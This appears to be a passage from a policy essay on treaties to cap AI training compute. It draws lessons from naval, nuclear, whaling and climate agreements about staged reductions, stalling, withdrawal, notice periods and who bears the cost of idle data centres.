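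In talks in October 1934, Japan demanded that all three navies have the same maximum. The United States and Britain refused. On 29 December Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required for withdrawal. Under the treaty's terms, Japan's withdrawal would end it for every party. A new conference opened in London in December 1935. Japan repeated its demand, failed again, and walked out on 15 January 1936.

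### Ratio, China or changing power?

Resentment of the ratio explains why Japan asked for the right to build a fleet as large as America's. Japan could not have paid for such a fleet, so the right would have been worth more as recognition than as a military advantage. But resentment does not explain the timing very well, because naval officers had objected to the ratio since 1921 and Japan had stayed in the treaty anyway.

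The bigger change was in China, where the Japanese army seized Manchuria in September 1931. The United States refused to recognise the conquest, and in March 1933 Japan announced that it was leaving the League of Nations. Japan had accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 partly because its leaders expected to get along with the Americans and the British. Now that its government meant to keep expanding in China, it had to plan for their opposition.

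The naval balance was changing too. Through the 1920s Japan built the ships it was allowed in the limited classes, while Congress would not fund the American ones, and Ferris puts the real ratio between Britain, the United States and Japan at almost 5:4:3. Then in March 1934 Congress authorised the navy to build up to its treaty limits. Japan could now expect its strength relative to the United States to fall even if everyone kept to the treaty. Powell's condition would apply here, since Japan's relative strength was greatest before the new ships arrived.

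But leaving the treaty made Japan's position worse. The civilian delegates of 1930 had rightly feared a building race that Japan could not afford. In 1940 Congress approved a 70% expansion of the American navy, far more than Japan could match. A government that cared only about relative strength should probably have kept the ratio. So expansion in China best explains when Japan left, and the long quarrel over the ratio helps explain why so few admirals remained to argue against leaving. The two causes are hard to separate further, because the quarrel also weakened the civilian politicians who might have restrained the army.

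Equal percentage cuts are the rule for sharing out a compute cap that most resembles the 5:5:3 naval ratio, since State B would have to accept an allowance permanently fixed at a tenth of State A's. A single ceiling for both states would avoid that insult, but there would still be a danger that one government signs and its successors treat the signature as a betrayal.

Japan's rivals also had a long time to respond. The battleship *Yamato*, which weighed nearly twice the old limit, entered service four years after construction began. In Gan's model of an AI pause, a country that breaks out of the pause reaches a decisive lead after six to eighteen months of full-speed progress.

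### Three phases that both sides completed

President George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, in July 1991. It limited long-range nuclear weapons mainly by capping the number of delivery vehicles (missiles and heavy bombers) and the number of warheads counted as belonging to them. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet diplomat, puts each side's arsenal in 1991 at 10,000 to 12,000 warheads. The treaty text, published by the Federation of American Scientists as *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, set fixed deadlines for the reductions.

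| Deadline after entry into force | Date | Delivery vehicles | Warheads | Warheads on ballistic missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | December 1997 | 2,100 | 9,150 | 8,050 |
| 60 months | December 1999 | 1,900 | 7,950 | 6,750 |
| 84 months | December 2001 | 1,600 | 6,000 | 4,900 |

Both countries had the same limits at every stage, but their weapons were counted differently. The first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, or 1,500 in total, while the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight each, or 1,440. This let negotiators allow for differences between the two forces and still announce equal limits, which might be useful for two countries that train AI models on different chips.

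The Soviet Union had to halve its force of heaviest land-based missiles, known in the West as the SS-18, to 154. FAS's *START* (1991), a summary from the week of the signing, reports that Moscow separately promised to eliminate 22 launchers for these missiles each year. The Americans could therefore find out before 2001 whether the Soviet Union was getting rid of them.

The breakup of the Soviet Union, five months after it signed START I, severely tested the treaty. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet weapons on their territory. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they joined Russia in a protocol that made all four states parties to the treaty and provided for the warheads to be moved to Russia or destroyed. The treaty took effect only in December 1994. Russia and the United States then met each deadline, and both used their inspection rights often. Arms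 Control Association's *START I at a Glance* counts 335 American and 243 Russian inspections in the first seven years.

Between the signing and the completion of the cuts, three American presidents held office, and Gorbachev, Boris Yeltsin and Vladimir Putin each led the government in Moscow. This is good evidence that later governments will sometimes carry out reductions promised by earlier ones, even after a country that signed no longer exists.

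### The next step fails

Bush and Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993, before START I had taken effect. The new treaty would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. These cuts were also to come in stages. The text reproduced in Interkomitet's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* has a first round begin as soon as the treaty takes effect and a further round begin when the first is complete.

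Neither round became binding. The United States Senate approved START II in January 1996, but the Russian parliament postponed its vote several times, including after American air strikes on Iraq in 1998 and during the war over Kosovo in 1999. Meanwhile, the two governments agreed to move the final deadline from the start of 2003 to the end of 2007. The Russian parliament approved the treaty in April 2000 on the condition that the Senate also accept agreements on missile defence, but the Senate never voted on them.

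The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building national shields against missiles. Russia regarded the treaty as the basis for any deep cuts, because defences matter more as arsenals shrink. Suppose a country expects to lose nine tenths of its warheads in a surprise attack. If it starts with 6,000, it has 600 left to retaliate with, and a shield that stops 100 of them makes little difference. If it starts with 1,500, it has 150 left, and the same shield stops two thirds of them. (These numbers are invented, and the American defences of the time could have stopped far fewer.) Similarly, as a compute cap falls, smaller and smaller secret clusters are enough to break it.

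In December 2001 the United States announced that it would leave the ABM Treaty, giving six months' notice as the text allowed. It left on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II.

### Why did only one schedule survive?

START I survived the dispute over missile defence. Its last reductions were due on 5 December 2001, eight days before the United States announced that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, so the timing was partly lucky. But Russia could still have left START I in response. Instead it abandoned START II, which had never taken effect, and stayed in START I until that treaty expired in 2009.

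One reason is that both parliaments had approved all three phases of START I before the first deadline, so no government had to win another vote in 1999 or 2001. Stopping a phase would have meant breaking or leaving the treaty. START II needed new approval in both capitals, so its opponents could block it just by delaying. They could also make their approval conditional on something else they wanted, as the Russian parliament did with missile defence. Consultations on a third treaty, START III, ran from 1997 to 2000 and ended without result, according to NTI, a nuclear security organisation.

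Miotti's draft and the MIRI draft both resemble START II in that each reduction would need fresh agreement after signing. A schedule fixed in the original treaty, like the one in START I, would avoid that. In 1991 the START negotiators could pick numbers for 2001 with some confidence, but nobody can say today how fast algorithms will improve by 2033, so a fixed schedule for compute might turn out far too loose or much stricter than intended.

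START I was also easier for Russia to carry out than START II. Russia was poor in the 1990s and could not have maintained the whole Soviet arsenal, so it would have had to retire many of the missiles it destroyed under START I anyway as they aged. American money helped pay for dismantling them. START II would have banned the multiple-warhead missiles at the centre of Russia's force, and Russia would have had to build hundreds of new missiles to stay level with the United States. START I's well-designed schedule therefore helped, but it was only part of the reason the cuts happened, since both governments already found them fairly easy.

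The next agreement supports this, since both countries were willing to go lower under a minimal treaty. In May 2002, a few weeks before START II was finally abandoned, President George W. Bush and Putin signed the short Moscow Treaty. It called for each side to have between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012, fewer than START II would have allowed. NTI points out that the treaty had no provisions for verification.

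### New START and the end of the limits

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, restored inspections and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It set no interim limits. Each country had seven years from February 2011 to reach the final numbers, and both met the deadline. In 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed.

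In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí hạt nhân* reports that Russia had proposed keeping the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, and that Russia says it received no answer.

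Accounts conflict on what replaced the treaty. Two days after it expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Russian newspaper Kommersant later wrote that since February there had been no treaty, no unspoken arrangement and no negotiations on a new treaty. Each government blames the other. Russia's envoy in Geneva, quoted in Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026), said that the United States wanted to be free to use its capacity to add warheads. Sputnik is Russian state media, but the claim overlaps with Kommersant's explanation that the United States did not want to limit itself while China was building up.

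China is the main obstacle to replacing the treaty. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On Agenda* gives estimates of more than 600 Chinese warheads and more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Washington will not accept new limits unless China joins, and China has long said that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts first. Russia wants the British and French arsenals counted as well, and France has announced that it will enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size. A two-country limit worked for decades while everyone else was far behind, but it became much harder to renew once a third country started catching up. The United States and China would face the same problem if State C in the illustrative case grew under an exemption.

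The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. According to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. *'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026) adds that it set no deadline or format and did not commit anyone to a new treaty. That morning Trump had told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building, the Chinese ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" to do. Xi's published remarks did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia cut first, but that omission may not mean much.

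This exchange may be the best available hint of how Beijing would respond to a compute cap. By those estimates, the United States leads China roughly 8 to 1 in warheads, close to its 7 to 1 lead in AI computing power. China has refused to freeze the warhead gap and has built more weapons while it waits for the United States to reduce its arsenal. A single ceiling on training runs would answer part of China's complaint, since the United States would have to come down to it at once, but it would not reduce the American stock of chips.

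### Why warheads were easier to cut

A few hundred nuclear warheads that survive an attack can destroy any country, so when each superpower had 10,000, the last several thousand added little to its safety. Trump said in November that "you only need about ten". Either government could give up half its arsenal and deter the other about as well as before. Training compute has not reached a similar surplus so far. A training run ten times as large has generally produced a better model, so a state that gives up the larger run loses something it wants.

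The superpowers also had nearly equal nuclear arsenals when they signed START I, so equal limits required similar cuts from each. Neither had to accept a lower limit than its rival, as Japan did in 1922, or give up a large lead, as the United States would if every country had the same limit on compute.

A limit of 6,000 warheads meant nearly the same thing in 2001 as in 1991. Missiles became somewhat more accurate over the decade, but the power of each permitted warhead did not triple every year. Negotiators could therefore set a number without having to keep revising it, and every cut reduced what each side's arsenal could do. START I reduced each arsenal by roughly half in seven years. If algorithmic efficiency triples annually, a treaty that aimed to halve what permitted training runs can achieve over the same period, measured by the operations the same results would have required in the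 first year, would have to cut the cap by a factor of more than 4,000.

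## Would states stall reviews or leave before the next reduction?

A government that has second thoughts about a falling cap can lawfully avoid the next reduction by withholding its approval or by leaving the treaty. Withholding approval usually does the government less harm, because it keeps its seat, its inspectors stay in the rival's data centres, and it never has to announce that it has changed its mind.

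### Letting a cut lapse

The MIRI draft has a fast procedure for lowering the cap. Under Article III, the Director-General of the technical body may change a FLOP threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless both members of the Executive Council, the United States and China, approve it.

Suppose that on 1 March the Director-General learns of a much more efficient training method and cuts the limit from 10^24 to 3×10^23 FLOP. The United States approves the cut, while China says it is still studying the evidence. (The roles could easily be reversed.) On 31 March the limit goes back to 10^24, although China has not broken any rule or voted against the cut. A developer who wanted to do a run of 8×10^23 FLOP has had to wait a month. At the rate in the MIRI calculation, a thousand H100s could then finish the run in under ten days.

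The developer would still need written approval from the inspectors, which the American inspectors could refuse. But Chinese inspectors could then refuse American runs of the same size, and the two governments would argue about the limit one training run at a time. The Director-General could also try to issue the cut again, but China could veto it.

Thirty days is a short time to check a claim about algorithms, especially if another country is keeping the evidence secret. A government with honest doubts might need longer, and its rival would have no good way to tell these doubts from stalling. A government could also hide its own algorithmic progress from the reviewers to keep the case for a cut from looking strong.

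Either government could also obstruct the technical body, because the council appoints the Director-General and adopts the budget by consensus. The United States did something similar at the World Trade Organization while remaining a member. It refused to approve new judges for the appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few left to hear new cases.

The consensus rule stops states from relaxing the thresholds under short-term pressure, as Scher and colleagues argue, but it also makes the thresholds hard to tighten. The draft also calls for a review conference only every three years. If efficiency triples annually, a limit left unchanged between conferences loosens 27-fold. The draft's restrictions on research should slow this, and Scher and colleagues accept that the three-year interval may be too long.

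### If the cut happened unless both sides stopped it

The parties could reverse the default, so that each cut takes effect unless both governments agree to delay or cancel it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that delaying a cut for a year would benefit State B by 3 units and harm State A by 2. Under the MIRI rule, B can get the delay by withholding its approval, and A gets nothing in return. Under the reversed rule, B would need A's consent and would have to offer something A values at 2 or more, such as extra inspections. B would still find this worthwhile, so the cut would come late under both rules, but A would be compensated under the reversed one.

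Now suppose the delay would leave A worse off by 5. The cut goes ahead under the reversed rule, but under the MIRI rule A has to offer B at least 3 to get it. B therefore has a reason to look reluctant about every reduction, even those it privately wants, and to ask for something in return. China might ask for relief from chip export controls, much as the Russian parliament tied START II to missile defence.

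Both cases assume that the two governments can reach a deal whenever one would benefit them both. Rivals often fail to, and the treaty's default then takes effect. The choice of default therefore probably matters more than one would conclude from these numbers.

A government that can't stall, however, has to accept the cut or leave. An automatic reduction could mean fewer delays and more withdrawals.

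### How often do states leave treaties?

States occasionally leave treaties. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 treaties concluded in those years, only 191, or 3.5%, had lost a member through formal withdrawal. Older treaties were more likely to have lost a member, and 14% of those from the late 1940s had. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a later study covering 1919 to 2019, finds more than 4,800 withdrawals and reports that states leave environmental treaties more often than security agreements.

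These figures are weak evidence about whether Washington or Beijing would leave a compute treaty. Many of the withdrawals are routine, such as when a state leaves an obsolete labour convention or replaces an old agreement with a newer one. The low withdrawal rate for security agreements is mildly encouraging, but it may partly reflect states being more careful about which of those they join.

Helfer's count also omits threats to leave, which can be effective. The United States once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, a 1929 treaty on airlines' liability, to get the liability rules changed. It got what it wanted and cancelled the notice before it took effect. A government facing an unwelcome reduction in the compute cap could make the same kind of threat every year.

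Most treaties survive the loss of one member. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that one in six withdrawals from an international organisation is followed by the organisation's death. A single departure is rarely the cause, because the remaining members adapt or band together. A compute treaty led by two rivals would be much more fragile. If either left, the other would have little reason to keep to the limit, and the remaining members could not replace the rival that left.

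### Whaling, Kyoto and Paris

A state makes an anticipatory exit when it leaves before a stricter obligation takes effect. The best-known environmental cases fit that description less well than one might expect.

| State and treaty | What it did | Obligation | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, whaling convention | Objected in late 1982 | No commercial catch from the 1985–86 season | About three years before it began |
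| Iceland, whaling convention | Left in June 1992 | The same | About six years after it began |
| Japan, whaling convention | Left in June 2019 | The same | More than thirty years after it began |
| Canada, Kyoto Protocol | Left on 15 December 2012 | Average emissions 6% below 1990 over 2008–2012 | 16 days before the period ended |
| United States, Paris Agreement | Left on 4 November 2020 | Its own target for 2025 | About four years before the target year |
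| United States, Paris Agreement | Left again on 27 January 2026 | Its own target for 2030 | About four years before the target year |

In July 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits to zero. It promised to reconsider the decision by 1990, but raising a catch limit takes a three-quarters majority. The ban therefore continues unless its opponents win over most of its supporters, which makes it a close precedent for a limit that keeps falling unless the parties agree to stop it.

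The convention also let a member exempt itself from a new limit by objecting within 90 days. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did so. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan did the same after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters. Japan still killed whales under permits for scientific research, which the convention allowed. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993 without leaving the convention.

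Iceland had not objected, so it could not use that exemption. After leaving, it founded a rival body, the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission, with other whaling countries. It rejoined the original convention in 2002 with a reservation to the ban. In September 2018, members voted 41 to 27 against Japan's proposal to restart commercial whaling. Japan gave notice that December, left the following June, and sent out whaling ships the next day.

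Norway's objection is the clearest example of a state avoiding a limit before it began. Iceland and Japan left the whaling convention after years of failing to change a rule they disliked. The right to object kept some whaling countries in the convention, but it would help little in a compute treaty. If the United States could exempt itself from a reduction and remain a member, China would have no reason to make the reduction either.

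Canada left the Kyoto Protocol to avoid being judged on its emissions target. The target was 6% below the 1990 level, but by 2010 its emissions were about 17% above it, and its environment minister, Peter Kent, estimated that complying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30% of that amount. Leaving required a year's notice, which Canada gave on 15 December 2011, so it was out just before the first period closed. A compute treaty that punished an illegal training run at its next annual review could have the same weakness, because a state can easily escape a penalty that applies only after it can leave.

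Both American withdrawals from the Paris Agreement followed elections, and neither came just before a binding cut was due. President Trump announced the first on 1 June 2017, but the agreement did not allow a party to give notice for the first three years and then required another year's wait. The exit took effect the day after the 2020 election, which Trump lost, and President Biden brought the country back in February 2021. By Trump's second term the three-year bar had expired, so the withdrawal took only a year.

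The delay gave American voters a chance to reverse the first decision to leave the Paris Agreement before it had done much damage. A compute treaty could require the same delay, but the other parties to Paris lost little by waiting for an American election. China would risk more by waiting if it thought the United States would start a much larger training run the day after leaving.

### Why let states leave at all?

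The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that escape clauses and similar flexibility can make deeper commitments acceptable, because a government risks less by promising a lot if it can get relief when circumstances change. Helfer makes the same argument about the right to withdraw, but adds that if exit is easy, states will later use it opportunistically and their partners will invest less in an agreement that may not last. If drafters try to make a treaty durable by making it too hard to leave, some states will refuse to sign and others may break the rules.

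An escape clause lets a state suspend one obligation for a limited time without withdrawing from the treaty. In a compute treaty, a government might skip one reduction for a year while the inspectors remained. A country can remove an emergency tariff after a year, but if it trains a stronger model during its exempt year, it will still have the model afterwards. Its rivals would probably insist on the same exemption, and then no state would make the reduction.

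The MIRI draft sets much harsher terms for withdrawal than Miotti's. It has the same "extraordinary events" test, but a departing state must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, help the others confirm that it will be unable to train or run dangerous systems. It must place its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making machines under control approved by the Executive Council, or permanently disable them. After it leaves, the other parties may still use sabotage or military force against it if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

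The "extraordinary events" test adds little, because the departing government decides for itself whether the events qualify. Having to surrender its chips would discourage a middle-sized country from leaving. It is hard to imagine the United States or China surrendering theirs, since a government that leaves to train larger models needs its chips. Keeping them would break the treaty, but the council could not easily respond, because it needs consensus and the departing government would be one of its two initial members. The other government could still act alone, but a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is hard to believe and dangerous to carry out.

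Scher and colleagues say that these conditions go beyond what they readily found in past treaties, and no government has experience with a clause that requires it to give up its most valuable computers. This unfamiliarity may make states less willing to sign. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger studied 619 environmental agreements in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (2020) and found that a state is more likely to sign one whose exit clause resembles those it has accepted before.

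Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, prefers an agreement with a planned end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for safely raising the compute limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. None of the older treaties Finke surveys specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. A government might find it easier to accept a limit if it knew the conditions for raising it.

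But a fixed end date also gives states a reason to stall. A state that wants to be free of the limit can refuse every proposed condition until the five years are up. Finke acknowledges that developers who expect the agreement to lapse will use its last years to prepare for a burst of training. The end date also creates the known final period that the unravelling argument starts from, whereas the MIRI draft has no expiry date. If the leading state was happy to keep its lead under the existing limit, it could instead try to prolong that limit by refusing to agree that conditions were safe enough.

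### When a notice period is too short

The response window is the time between the start of a breakout and the point when it is too late to respond. If a treaty's notice period is shorter than the time other members need to prepare a response, a state can break out legally by preparing first and then giving notice.

Suppose State A has its chips and data ready when it gives notice, and State B needs nine months to get ready. With the four months' notice that Finke recommends, B would be five months behind. With Miotti's six months, B would be three months behind, and with the MIRI draft's twelve months, B would be ready before A could lawfully begin. In Gan's model, a breakout can produce a decisive lead in as little as six months, so a five-month head start could be enough for A to win.

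If state A gives notice that it is leaving, state B may also have to give notice before it can leave. If B takes a month to decide whether to follow, the treaty restrains it for a month longer than A, unless one state's departure releases the others, as Japan's did under the Washington naval treaty.

Finke recommends a short notice period in case a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, and members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. A long notice period, however, protects members from each other. The United States and China would probably worry more about each other than about outsiders, which favours the longer period.

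Some evidence suggests that states see the value of a longer wait. Peacock and colleagues report that Koremenos and Nau found that notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements tend to be longer where states have more reason to cheat. Peacock and colleagues also find that states are more likely to sign environmental treaties with longer notice periods, although such treaties are rare. Finke's four months would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the same 86 agreements.

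When the cap falls every year, a long notice period may force governments to give notice of withdrawal before anyone knows how large the next cut will be. For example, a government that must give twelve months' notice has to do so by January 2030 to avoid a cut due in January 2031. A cautious government might give notice every year and cancel it if the cut turned out to be tolerable. Its rival would then have to prepare for a race every year, and those preparations could cause one.

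All of this assumes that the departing state serves out its notice. In March 1993, North Korea gave the three months' notice required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal with one day left. In January 2003, it resumed the withdrawal and said one more day's notice was enough. Many governments have never accepted this as valid, but North Korea went on to test a nuclear weapon in 2006.

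### The rush before each reduction

A state that intends to stay also has a reason to act before the next cut. Suppose the cap falls threefold every January and efficiency rises threefold during each year. Because the cap stays fixed between cuts, a run at the limit on 31 December achieves as much as a run three times as large would have achieved the previous January. The cut removes that gain the next day. Every developer would therefore want to do its largest run in December, and one that missed the date would need most of another year to catch up. This resembles the temptation to order one last enormous run before negotiations begin, but it would recur every year.

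Smaller and more frequent cuts would reduce the rush to start training runs before each cut. If efficiency multiplies by g each year and the parties make n equal cuts a year, the last run before a cut has an advantage of g^(1/n) over the first run after it. If efficiency triples each year, that is a factor of 3 for annual cuts, about 1.3 for quarterly ones and 1.1 for monthly ones. But if every cut needs the approval of both governments, monthly cuts give each of them twelve chances a year to stall. The treaty would also need a rule for runs that start before a cut and finish after it. If such runs may continue, developers will start as many as they can in the last week before the cut.

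States may also change what they invest in before a limit is renegotiated. The economist Bård Harstad modeled this for climate treaties in *Climate Contracts* (2012). In his model, countries invest too little in clean technology when their agreement is short or close to expiring, because a country that can cut emissions cheaply expects its partners to demand larger cuts in the next round. Suppose a technology costs 6 and would save a country 10, but the next negotiation will take away half that saving. The country would pay 6 to keep 5, so it doesn't invest, even though the technology would save more than it costs.

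A government preparing for a compute review would face a temptation similar to the one in Harstad's model, which is not about AI. If its companies could manage comfortably with small training runs, its rival would ask for a lower limit. The government might therefore encourage them to build more data centres and sign long contracts for electricity, so that a deep cut would look very expensive.

Harstad's remedy is to tighten the limits towards the end of the agreement, which makes clean technology more valuable and encourages countries to invest in it. That is a good argument for a falling limit on emissions. A falling limit on compute would also encourage investment in ways to get the same results with less, but many of these are better training algorithms, and each improvement would require the limit to fall again.

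## Who would bear the loss on computing capacity left idle?

Companies are already building data centres on a scale that would make a deep cut expensive, whether or not their governments encourage them. As of October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expected to make $720–740 billion in capital investments in 2026, including $220 billion by Amazon, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Most of the money goes on chips and the buildings that house them.

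Chinese companies spend much less than American ones. The Rhodium Group, an American research firm, expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, according to *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). That total excludes ByteDance, one of China's largest buyers of chips, because it is not listed. Rhodium puts China's build-out at 15–20% of the American level. The credit-rating agency Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend $140–165 billion and the six largest American ones to spend more than $785 billion (Caixin Global, 2026).

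A falling cap would turn some of this into stranded compute, meaning chips and data centres that lose value because a limit forbids their most valuable use.

### What a training cap leaves in use

A cap on training wastes less computing capacity than a cap on chips, because a data centre barred from training larger models can still run existing ones, whereas an owner who has to dismantle chips is left with scrap.

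How much less depends on how companies divide their chips between training models and running them for customers (inference). Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had to disclose some of this when it filed to sell shares in October. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of it on serving customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, published by Tom's Hardware, estimates that at least $5.9 billion, about two thirds, went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

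A cap would not necessarily idle two thirds of Anthropic's chips, because only some of the computing on those chips goes into the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took about 10% of research and development computing at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. If Anthropic resembles these companies, final runs take only about 6–15% of its total computing.

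The true exposure is probably between 6% and two thirds. Many experiments exist to prepare for a large run and would be much less useful if the large run were illegal. But a company limited to small runs might experiment more, to get as much as possible out of each one. The draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid much of that research, which would idle more chips than the training limit alone.

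The share of computing capacity exposed to a training cap is smaller across the whole industry, because the leading laboratories probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), much of the rest probably goes to selecting advertisements and posts for social media feeds, generating images or running freely available models. A training cap would hardly affect those uses.

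Anthropic also says that its customers want more computing than it can supply, so it could presumably sell them some of the capacity it now uses for training. But if every developer did this at once, the price of computing would fall. Companies have bought chips expecting to sell access to better models than today's, and a cap that kept pace with algorithmic efficiency would prevent those models from being developed.

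### A worked example

Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips and writes off $20 billion of their value each year for five years. After two years, their book value is $60 billion. If a cut in the cap then idles half of the chips, $30 billion of that value is at risk. If the company can put the idle chips to other work at 70% of their value, it keeps $21 billion and loses $9 billion. If a cap on chips forces it to destroy them instead, it loses all $30 billion.

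| Cut comes after | Book value ($bn) | Value of the idled half ($bn) | Loss with reuse at 70% ($bn) | Loss if destroyed ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80 | 40 | 12 | 40 |
| 2 years | 60 | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| 3 years | 40 | 20 | 6 | 20 |
| 4 years | 20 | 10 | 3 | 10 |

These numbers are invented. Book value is only a rough guide to what an owner loses, because chips that earn more than they cost are worth more than their book value, and chips that a newer generation has made obsolete are worth less.

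The table shows one benefit of advance notice, which is that a company told of a cut two years ahead gets two more years' use of the chips it already owns. Notice also lets the company avoid some losses by buying fewer chips in the meantime. Five years' notice would eliminate the book loss on existing chips. But at the rate assumed in the illustrative case, a fixed cap loosens 243-fold in five years, so a treaty that delayed cuts until every chip wore out would not restrain much.

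### Who is left with the idle chips?

Anthropic rents most of its computing, and its contracts determine who would lose money first. It owes Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 and Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033, whether or not it uses the chips. It has also agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but either side can end that contract on 90 days' notice once the initial periods finish in early 2027. If a cap left chips idle after that, Anthropic would still have to pay Amazon and Google, but it could end the SpaceXAI contract, which could leave SpaceXAI with an unused data centre.

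IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. About 80% of that could not be cancelled or would be owed regardless of use, according to the report. A change in the law sometimes releases a company from a contract, but Anthropic might have trouble using that defence because a training cap would not make it illegal to rent chips.

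These commitments also depend on rapid growth. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest deals will average about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice its annualized revenue in mid-2026. If a cap on new models slowed that growth, the company might not be able to pay. The loss would pass to Amazon, Google and the other suppliers, and from them to their lenders. JPMorgan expects the largest AI companies to borrow $450 billion on the market for safer corporate bonds in 2027, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. Pension funds and insurers buy many such bonds, so savers with no interest in AI would share the loss. The worked example leaves out these losses, which could easily matter more than the $9 billion.

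The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, so owners would have a strong claim to compensation if it confiscated or destroyed their chips. Their claim would be weaker under a cap on training, because they would keep their chips and could still use them profitably, and American courts seldom treat a rule that only lowers the value of property as a taking. Congress could probably refuse to pay in that case, but it might compensate the owners to weaken their opposition.

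### When a promise to pay encourages building

Compensating owners for a cut can encourage them to build data centres that aren't worth the cost. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and is equally likely to be worth $14 billion, if there is no cut, or $4 billion, if there is. On average it will be worth $9 billion, so nobody builds it. If the government promises to make up any shortfall below the $10 billion cost, the owner can expect either $14 billion or $10 billion, an average of $12 billion, and builds it. The public then has a 50% chance of having to pay the owner $6 billion.

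Economists have long known about this problem. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro showed in *The Taking of Land* (1984) that landowners who expect full compensation build too much on land the government may need. The problem has also occurred in practice. Under the Kyoto Protocol, some chemical plants could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a waste gas with a very strong warming effect. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) found that Russian plants generated far more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it.

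The usual remedy is a cut-off date, after which new capacity doesn't qualify for compensation. The Montreal Protocol's fund adopted one and would not pay to convert factories that opened after 25 July 1995. A compute treaty could deny compensation for chips ordered after the negotiations became public. This would work only if companies believed the government would keep to the date even if half the industry faced bankruptcy.

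### Three cases in which somebody paid

Industrial countries set up the Multilateral Fund in 1990 to help developing countries give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It covers the extra cost of switching, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. The donors had used most of the chemicals, and they needed China and India to join. They have contributed more than $4 billion since 1991. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million in yearly instalments to close its CFC factories by 2010, with each instalment depending on proof that production had fallen. China closed the last of them in 2007. The arrangement was cheap and mostly worked, although scientists later traced illegal production to eastern China that took place after China had accepted the money.

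In 1993 the United States agreed to buy uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, in a programme known as Megatons to Megawatts. The Americans feared that somebody would steal the material, and Russia badly needed the money. Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and had earned about $17 billion by the time deliveries ended in 2013. An American company sold the diluted uranium to power companies as fuel, so American taxpayers bore little of the cost. But when a price dispute threatened the deal in the late 1990s, Congress had to provide $325 million to keep it going.

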